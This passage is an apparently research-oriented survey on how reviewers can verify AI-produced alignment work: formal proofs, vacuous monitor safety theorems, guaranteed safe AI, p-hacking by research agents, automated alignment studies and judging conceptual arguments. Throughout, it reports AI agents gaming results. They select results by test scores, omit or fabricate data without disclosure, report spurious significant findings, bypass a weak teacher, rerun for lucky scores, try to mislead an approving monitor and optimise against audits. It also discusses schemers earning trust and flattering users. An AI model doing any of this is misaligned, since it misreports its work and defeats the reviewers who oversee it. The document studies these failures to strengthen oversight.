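Reviewers can avoid both problems by writing the statement themselves before the agent starts. This is roughly what happened with the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of it in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't adjust the statement to fit what they could prove.

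The absence of a proof is harder to interpret than a missing test score. Unraveling requires the receiver to know that the sender has the evidence, but a true statement may be too hard to prove. The Riemann hypothesis went without a proof for 167 years, and anyone who took this as a sign that it was false would have been mistaken. Reviewers can still refuse to rely on a property until someone proves it, but they shouldn't conclude that the agent is hiding a failure.

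### Does the statement mean what it seems to?

Lean can't tell whether a statement is the one that the author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

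In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis's version in effect asked for two primes p and q with p + q − n = 0, instead of p + q = n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even n from 6 upward. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis examined, 3 + 3 gives the right total only for 6.

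Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. About 290 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and Xena reports that the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already defines the zeta function, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the theorem had a proof. This reasoning works for honest mistakes, since a wrong definition would probably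 have made the theorem false, but it doesn't protect against someone who weakens a definition to make the proof easier.

### A safety theorem that is true but empty

Suppose an AI agent proves this about a monitor that is supposed to block harmful commands:

for every command x in S, if x is harmful, then the monitor blocks x

S is the set of commands with at most 200 characters. The monitor checks these perfectly and lets longer commands through without checking them. Suppose the software the monitor will run in adds a 300-character header to every command. Then no command in actual use belongs to S, so the monitor never blocks anything. The theorem is still true, and every kernel will still accept the proof.

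A reviewer could check this by counting how many of 10,000 logged commands belong to S. In this case, none do. If 9,000 did, the theorem would be useful against accidents, but an agent that wanted to cause harm could use one of the longer commands. The safest assumption is the skeptical one, that the monitor blocks nothing outside S. If reviewers assume this, an agent that wants approval gains by proving the theorem for a larger set.

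Even if S contained every possible command, the theorem would depend on a formal definition of "harmful". If that definition is a list of forbidden operations, someone has to check that the list is complete. The proof may also be about a simplified description of the monitor. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, notes that verification tools often check a model of a system instead of the system itself. Some newer tools avoid this by proving properties of the actual code, but what happens when the code runs still depends on the hardware and the people around it.

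Each assumption about that environment works like an extra axiom. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, estimated that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The Riemann proof adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. If a safety proof needs ten assumptions about the real world, each with an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent.

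### Guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to make proofs like this the basis of AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework with three parts. A safety specification defines what counts as safe, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier establishes, either with certainty or with some probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

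For example, suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient a drug. The specification could be that the amount of the drug in the blood stays below a limit, and the world model could be equations for how fast the body removes the drug. A proof would then cover every dose the system might choose. If the patient has a kidney disease that the equations leave out, the proof remains valid but the patient may get an overdose.

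Since 2024, the verifier's part has become much easier because AI systems can write proofs on a scale that people could not. A good example in software is con-leche, which has a precise specification and very little of the outside world to model. These advances came from mathematics and software verification, though, and they help much less with the other two parts.

Most of the criticism concerns those parts. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) uses information theory to argue that no specification can fully capture harm if harm is defined by something outside the system. This is a serious objection to a general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm, but a weaker one to narrower specifications, such as that an agent can't alter its own log. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the approach conceded that defining harm and building a world model are both difficult.

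*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that DNA synthesis machines don't come with proofs that nobody can use them to make smallpox, and drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash. It argues that such proofs would be so valuable that some should already exist if they were remotely practical. AI's ability to write proofs with little human effort weakens this argument for software, where writing the proof was much of the difficulty. It helps less with a DNA machine, because someone still has to specify which sequences are dangerous and predict what a buyer could do with several harmless-looking orders.

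The defenders' reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that the approach deserves serious investment even though it doesn't solve every risk from AI. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another agreed with much of the criticism but thought AI could still help a great deal with securing software.

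That also seems the most promising use in alignment research. An AI system could prove, for instance, that an agent's isolated test environment has no network connection, and reviewers could check the proof without trusting the system. To prove that a model isn't scheming, it would first need a formal definition of scheming that applies to a neural network's billions of numbers, and reviewers would have to judge for themselves whether that definition was right.

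## 2025–2026: experiments run by AI research agents

Much of alignment research is experimental, and a good experimental result can come from luck, whereas a valid proof of a false statement can't. The usual way to check an experiment is to run it again, which raises the question of what a rerun proves.

Suppose an agent tries 20 training methods and tests each on 100 safety questions. A model trained with any of them would pass 70 percent of such questions in the long run. If chance moves the scores independently, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, the best of the 20 will typically be about 79. The agent reports that score and supplies the trained model. If the model always answers the same way, a reviewer who repeats the test with the same questions will get 79 again. Training a new model with the same method and testing it on new questions would probably give a score closer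 to 70.

An exact rerun is worth doing because it shows that the result can be obtained and that the agent didn't make it up. But it can't show whether the result is typical of everything the agent tried. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a result can look reproducible even though the researcher picked the setup because it gave the desired answer.

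### How AI scientist systems pick their results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a research task and produce a finished paper. The systems had to sort sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented this task so the underlying models couldn't have seen it in training.

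Machine learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep the third (the test set) for one final measurement. If they look at test scores while choosing what to report, that measurement is no longer fair.

To see whether the systems chose results by their test scores, Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from a logged project, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a copy in which only the order of the test scores was reversed. A system that chose by training and validation scores would pick the same candidate from both sets. Both systems favored candidates with strong test scores, even when the other scores were weak. This needn't involve any intent to mislead, since the component that picks the best result has access to the test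 scores.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels at random, so a score clearly above 80 or 70 percent, respectively, would suggest that something was wrong. They found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset, without saying so in the papers they wrote, and some of the resulting scores were above those limits.

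The AI Scientist v2 also chose the easiest datasets more often when it could see the best previous score on each one. The easiest group made up 18 percent of its choices from 20 datasets without those scores and 47 percent with them.

### Significant results where there is no effect

Those systems ran on models that are now outdated. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested current models in November 2026. They simulated a trial of an imaginary job-support program with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, none of which the program affected.

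By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time (a p-value of at most 0.05). An analyst who picked one outcome in advance would therefore find a significant effect in about 5 percent of these trials. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent. The highest rate among the four agents they tested was 98 percent.

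Trying many outcomes is enough to produce rates like these. If the 18 outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant by luck is

1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 60 percent

and the agents could also choose among subgroups and ways of setting up the analysis. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had decided which analyses to count after looking at the data.

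Asking for a compelling finding invites this behavior, and other studies also show how much the request matters. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each. When they told Claude Code to look for supporting results, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 percent of its runs, up from 10 percent, but its numerical estimates barely changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, so a reviewer could have checked every estimate and found nothing wrong.

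*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyze product experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended dubious techniques, such as removing the data from unfavorable days. Some employees had more or less asked for this, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches.

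If reviewers of safety research give higher marks to reports that contain a compelling finding, training on those marks amounts to asking for one, though the reviewers probably won't ask explicitly.

### What reviewers miss

A selected analysis can be sound in itself. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents reached opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of a panel of three human experts agreed in 31 of the 40 cases they examined. Analyses on both sides of each question passed, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to think that an equally careful analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

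Omissions are especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

People don't do well on tests like this either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a manuscript. 68 percent didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

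Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor judge whether a paper had a hidden flaw. It was right 51 percent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the agent's logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from Luo and colleagues of 53.7 and 81.5 percent.

Newer agents still often fail basic checks, though some do much better than others. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reanalyzes a benchmark in which nine agents each submitted 15 papers. Its integrity checks include whether the code matches the paper and whether each number can be traced to its source. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed overall, and 11 of those came from GPT-6 Astra. The overall standard is strict. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90 percent of the individual checks on average, but only four of its papers passed overall.

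### Agents that gave up their best claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with about six days and $3,000 of model use. Those papers' authors then graded the agents' results as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results when the experiments didn't work out. But one of the graders thought the results reflected choices made after the fact.

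The negative results were weak, however. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's input data and concluded that no such signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap".

In alignment research, a negative result can be the one everyone hopes for, such as finding no deception in a model. If a model deceives its users in 5 percent of conversations, an agent that examines 20 conversations has a 36 percent chance of finding no deception (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). It would have to examine 59 to get that chance below 5 percent. An agent that honestly reports "we looked for deception and found none" after 20 conversations has hidden nothing, but its report is weak evidence of safety. Reviewers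 need to ask how common the behavior would have to be for the test to be likely to find it.

### The weak-to-strong study

Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers show how far tighter controls can help. In the April 2026 study, nine copies of Claude scored 0.97 and human researchers scored 0.23 at weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

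The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Anthropic then tried the two best methods on tasks that the agents hadn't worked on:

| | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The 0.47 was still twice what the best human method achieved. But when the researchers used the agents' best method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this trial was simple and covered only one idea, but says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they have. Rerunning the original experiment wouldn't have revealed this, because it would have used the same models and data.

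Some agents also found ways to raise the score that bypassed the weak teacher altogether. The researchers noticed and disqualified those entries.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

The August 2026 study had more safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
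- deception
- hallucination
- compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- obedience to instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model. Every method went through the same steps:

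1. An agent reads earlier research and the current leaderboard, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method but contains no results. The system freezes this paper so that nobody can change it later.
3. One AI monitor checks that the code follows the rules, and another checks that the paper describes what the code really does.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes.
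5. A separate evaluator scores the model on questions that the agent never sees.
6. The score goes on the leaderboard, with the frozen paper attached.

The score combines three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

closed fraction = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10 percent on the other gets 0.3, whereas one that closes 50 percent on both gets 0.5. If the score on any one benchmark fails to improve, the overall result is zero.

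The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leaderboard's top method and tested it on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. It beat the untrained model in all ten cases. This is good evidence because the extra benchmark played no part in choosing the methods.

Chen and colleagues ran two more tests, one on models up to 4.7 times larger and one with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model. For both tests, they picked the leading method that scored best on the extra benchmark. The gains carried over to the larger models, and the chosen methods did better in almost all the Petri comparisons. They also tested the larger models on the extra benchmark, so a method that happened to suit its questions could have had an advantage there. Petri is the cleaner test because they didn't use it to choose methods,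 although one Claude model served as both auditor and judge.

Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In their summary, however, they write that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. A statistical check disqualified any method that clearly reduced them, but it used only 200 questions for instruction following, so it could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

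### The best of 150

On average, the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the best score among so many is partly luck. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the top score would then be

true quality + 2.6σ

If the noise is 3 points, the winner would look almost 8 points better than it is.

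Real methods differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Suppose the true qualities also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, and the best of 150 scores about 17 points above average. About 14 of those points reflect real quality and 3.5 are luck, so the winner is probably very good, but its score is still too high.

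Chen and colleagues compared the agents with human researchers. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead and cost about $4 per agent-hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

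The agents could see their scores and try again, but the researchers couldn't. The researchers had about four ideas per failure, and if those ideas were equally good, luck would raise the best score only about one σ above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero under the study's rules, though someone who got a zero might have fixed the problem on a second attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude more modestly that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people can then refine those methods.

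Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs where the agents started from a human idea and 30 where they chose their own direction.

### The 39 flagged methods

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and looked for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other cases, agents tried to get around the rules on training data or mislead the monitor that approved methods.

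Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became the method that Chen and colleagues reported. The monitor may have missed others. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to show.

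The count of attempts has to include repeated runs of the same method. If an agent runs one model ten times and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.5σ above the average run, even though the agent lists only one method.

### Every attempt on the overseer's machines

A human researcher can try an idea on a laptop, dislike the result and never mention it. AI agents usually work on machines that their overseers control, so the overseers can record everything the agents do. In the August study, an agent could get an official score only from the evaluator, and every score went on the leaderboard. Reviewers therefore knew N, the number of scores the agents could have chosen from, and could estimate how much luck had added to the best score.

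*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 AI research systems and found that developers report the number of attempts and the method for choosing among them for 67 percent of the systems. They release the random seeds or run records that others would need to check this for only 38 percent.

AI agents have another advantage, which is that researchers can reset them and run them again on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct p-values. Suppose an agent reports an effect with a p-value of 0.02. They run its code on many random subsamples of the data and sort these by whether the analysis gives a p-value of at most 0.02. Then they give fresh copies of the agent some subsamples from each group and see how often it chooses the same analysis again. The correction is

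corrected p = p × λ

where λ is the chance that the agent chooses the analysis when it looks at least this good, divided by the chance that it chooses it at all. If those chances are 60 and 20 percent, λ is 3 and the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the same analysis regardless of how good it looks, λ is 1 and nothing changes.

In simulations, this method brought the rate of false findings down to near 5 percent. It needs many replays, and the agent has to pick the same analysis often enough to count. It also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately. It corrects only for the agent's choices, so the replays won't reveal whether a person kept rewording the request until a good result appeared.

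### Which remedy closes which gap

Logs, preregistration, held-out data and reruns deal with different problems, so having one doesn't make up for the lack of another.

| Remedy | What it prevents or reveals | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log of runs | Hidden attempts | The agent works elsewhere, or nobody reads the log properly |
| Preregistration | Changing the question or analysis after seeing the results | The agent registers many studies and reports one |
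| Test on a model not yet released | Tuning a method to the model that will test it | A real effect may not carry over to the new model |
| Held-out data | Tuning a method to the test questions | People use the same data too often |
| Independent rerun | Invented results and lucky training runs | The rerun repeats a flaw in the design |

A log is most useful if the agent can't edit it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can add to its records but not change earlier entries. The records include the plans it made before each experiment, every call to an outside model, and a label marking each claim as exploratory or not. A single program regenerates all the reported numbers without using AI. The agent keeps these records itself, so a reviewer would have more reason to trust a copy on a separate server.

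Someone also has to read the logs, which are often too long for people. Chen and colleagues' AI monitor had to work through them in pieces. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers have a hidden flaw, and an auditor with full records judges 81.5 percent of both flawed and sound papers correctly. It will flag about 82 flawed papers and 167 sound ones, so two thirds of its warnings will be false alarms, and it will miss 18 flawed papers. Counting attempts avoids most of this difficulty because a program can do it.

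The frozen papers in the August study are a form of preregistration, the practice of recording a hypothesis and method before seeing any result. Freezing a paper stops an agent from inventing a new explanation for a lucky score, but the agent could still freeze 150 papers and present only the best one, so the leaderboard has to list them all.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers have without preregistration. Vaccaro ran a standard psychology experiment on AI models in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the wording and the way of handling unusual answers. The experiment measured anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand influences an estimate. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across versions. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a check on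 the result. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers, in a preregistration template, to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a plan.

Preregistration works in most sciences because the data don't exist yet, so it fails when the data come from an AI model that anyone can query before registering. Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to testing their plan on the first suitable model released after they register. Over the period the paper studied, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

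The experiment covered 20 models and 11 ways of asking questions. In one task, the models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and none were. In the other, they had to say which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. When a setup produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce it on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the meals. In Thomas and colleagues' own preregistered test, the false finding did not recur in 6 of 7 cases.

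The meals result is less impressive than it looks, because a model needed to choose the second day only 53 times out of 100 to count as giving a false finding. If every model had chosen a day at random each time, the next model would have stayed below 53 about 69 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent in the experiment. Much of the protection may therefore come from chance results failing to repeat, which retesting the same model could also reveal.

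Alignment researchers have a particular reason to like this approach, since the next model is usually the one they want to make safe. They could settle on a training method now and apply it once to the next model. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because a method that really worked on the old model may not work on a different one.

**Held-out data.** An extra benchmark gives an unbiased score only if nobody has used it to choose the method. If researchers try five equally good methods on it and report the best score, luck raises that score by about 1.2 standard deviations. They can keep a second extra benchmark for the final measurement, as the August study did with Petri. How much the held-out test differs from the tests used to choose the method also matters. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues scored the agents' methods on some text-based games and held out others from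 the same collection, so the result shows less about behavior outside such games.

Retraining the winning method several times, and leaving out the lucky first score, gives a fair estimate of how well it does on that test. A reviewer can also rerun a random sample of all the logged attempts to find out what is typical. Rerunning ten of 150 would take about five hours of training, at half an hour each. Reusing the agent's code repeats any mistakes in it, so for an important result someone should write new code from the frozen description. That is practical in the August study because the monitor rejects papers that omit details needed to reproduce the method.

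### What the score leaves out

Even if an agent's overseers did all of this, they would still have to decide whether the benchmark measures what they care about. In the August study, deception meant stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured". A method could eliminate such statements, but the model might still not disclose a flaw in its own research.

Some failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve, and these failures may matter most. Chen and colleagues mention failures that are new in the most capable models, or that were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a test. Others may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so a single test takes far longer than the half-hour training runs in the study.

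A test also stops being independent once agents optimize for it. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it tried to raise the model's score on Petri, which had been the final check in the main study. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one way of doing well in audits without behaving better elsewhere. But the winning score of 65 percent was the best of more than 50 attempts to do well on that kind of audit. Reviewers would need another test to find out whether the model had become safer in ordinary use, and an argument that this test was closer to ordinary use than Petri.

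## 2024–2026: conceptual arguments and overall safety assessments

No experiment or proof will settle whether one safety test is closer to ordinary use than another, because the question is conceptual. People can still make progress on such questions by debating arguments, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*.

Carlsmith stresses that research counts as conceptual because of how people can evaluate it, not because of how much thought went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. In alignment, the category includes accounts of how an AI system could come to cause harm, attempts to define agency, and overall strategies. Some of this work becomes testable later, but reviewers must judge it with the methods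 available at the time.

### Good cases for false conclusions

Most conceptual arguments aren't verifiable claims, because a skilled writer can often make a persuasive case for a false conclusion. Suppose reviewers think a conclusion is equally likely to be true or false, and an AI agent can write a convincing argument for 90 percent of true conclusions and 60 percent of false ones. After reading a convincing argument, the reviewers should put the chance that the conclusion is true at

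0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent

If the agent can't produce a convincing argument, the chance that its conclusion is true falls to 20 percent, so reviewers still learn something from a missing argument. But if the agent becomes a better writer and can argue convincingly for 90 percent of false conclusions, as it can for true ones, the chance is 50 percent with or without a convincing argument. Assuming the worst about conclusions that lack one then achieves nothing, because the agent can argue for a false conclusion as easily as for a true one.

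Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a police investigator who hears a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi. The investigator doubts that this suspect could have invented it, so it counts as evidence of innocence. The same story from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence. The strength of an argument as evidence therefore depends partly on what its author could have written if the conclusion were false.

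### Objections that a reader can check

Some conceptual contributions are much closer to being verifiable. Suppose an agent's report defines a deceptive model as one that says things it believes are false. A critic replies that a model could mislead people using only true statements, for instance by reporting only its three best test runs out of 50. A reader can immediately see that this case is possible and that the definition leaves it out, regardless of who raised it or why. If the critic also suggests separating lying from misleading, a reader can confirm that the two differ, though someone still has to decide which matters for a particular safety decision.

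A logical gap can be equally clear once someone points to it. Cooper and colleagues include this argument, which is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique makes the plausible but invalid objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what someone believes, which is an ordinary fact. A better critique objects to the second premise, because calling all the person's beliefs true includes endorsing their moral beliefs. Three human experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and gave the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first a 0.9 and praised its insight, which was one of the model's largest mistakes in the study.

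Counterexamples aren't always clear-cut either. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one AI model repeatedly attack a definition with counterexamples while another repaired it, for 20 concepts such as "friend", "expert" and "to lie". One chain began by defining a game as an activity done for fun. The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. All five human raters accepted it, as did the AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five human raters said it isn't a game.

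The raters were the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students. On average, they accepted 32 percent of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60 percent. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and Opus disagreed, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

The people also disagreed with each other, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 57 to 78 percent of the counterexamples. Two people who each accepted 32 percent at random would agree about 56 percent of the time, so some pairs agreed little more often than chance. Drucker and Mahowald still find a real signal in the ratings, because overall agreement was above chance and people tended to find the same counterexamples important.

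More rounds of attack and repair didn't produce better definitions. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, while its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48 to 9 percent, so most later repairs responded to invalid counterexamples. Human philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, but Drucker and Mahowald didn't test whether people would do better than the models in 50 quick rounds.

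### How well people and models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues built a larger test on the idea that people can agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, someone who accepts a moral theory and someone who rejects it may both recognize that an objection to it is serious. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several questions, including whether its claims were correct, how central its target was to the text, and how much it weakened that target.

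Four of the experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them, to see how far they agreed. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Each person's scores differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterward. GPT-5's scores, the closest of any model tested, differed by 0.17.

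The experts had an advantage over GPT-5 in this comparison because the average included their own scores but not GPT-5's. They also had similar interests and had worked on the same scoring guide, so a more varied group might have agreed less. Still, only three large disagreements remained after discussion. In one case, the experts largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

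The models could tell good critiques from bad ones to some extent. In a ranking test where random guessing gave an error of 0.173, GPT-5's error was 0.080. But Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well by recognizing style, because AI-written critiques in the collection were usually weak and the researchers' own long critiques were usually strong. An agent that learned to imitate the researchers' style could exploit a judge that relied on style.

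Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes well within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well be better judges.

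These results are fairly encouraging for reviewers who have time to discuss each argument with other experts. But an expert took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and a safety assessment could rest on hundreds of longer arguments. Even if reviewers agree that an objection to deploying a model is serious, they still have to decide whether to deploy it.

### Insights that never reach the reviewer

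Even a perfect judge of arguments can judge only arguments that someone presents. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one critic described asking an AI system whether a paper is missing any key idea. The critic can usually confirm an omission that the system names, but has nothing to check if the system says that the paper looks good. The critic reported that current systems sometimes flatter the user and fail to mention a basic confusion.

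The missing-score rule doesn't work here, because reviewers don't know whether the agent has an insight to disclose. If they assumed the worst, they would reject every argument the agent hadn't criticized, including sound ones. An agent could also get around this rule by attaching a few trivial criticisms to everything it wrote.

Another commenter suggested accepting an incomplete list of problems. It might be enough for an AI system to mention the considerations it already knows well, or to raise important ones about as well as human researchers do. Reviewers could test for the second by planting errors, which Carlsmith proposes for a related purpose. If they hide 20 conceptual errors in a set of papers and an agent reports 18, that is good evidence that the agent will usually mention the kinds of errors people know how to plant. It is weaker evidence about errors no person has thought of,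 which are the ones reviewers most need the agent's help to find.

### Starting with work that experiments can check

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental and mathematical parts of alignment research first, since people can check them fairly well. The automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work.

Some of these experiments would test debate and other methods for checking an output. Researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results with the system's help. For forecasting, they could use events from after the training data ends. Philosophy has fewer known answers, but Carlsmith thinks philosophers agree fairly often on narrower questions, such as whether an objection is forceful. The ratings Cooper and colleagues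 collected give this some support.

Other experiments would study the system that produces the work. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2, which gives some evidence about how a system that has mastered level 2 would handle level 3. They could also look inside the system for signs that it is trying to answer correctly. If they could establish that it is, they might trust work they couldn't check directly, as people often do with an honest colleague.

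Carlsmith argues that the plan is not circular because people can build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves. A harder problem is that a scheming system could behave well at levels 1 and 2 to earn trust at level 3, so the plan depends on ruling out scheming by some other means. The plan also needs enough safe tasks with reliable feedback. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* treats the existence of such tasks as a crux for whether automated alignment research can keep up at all.

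### What does an experiment measure?

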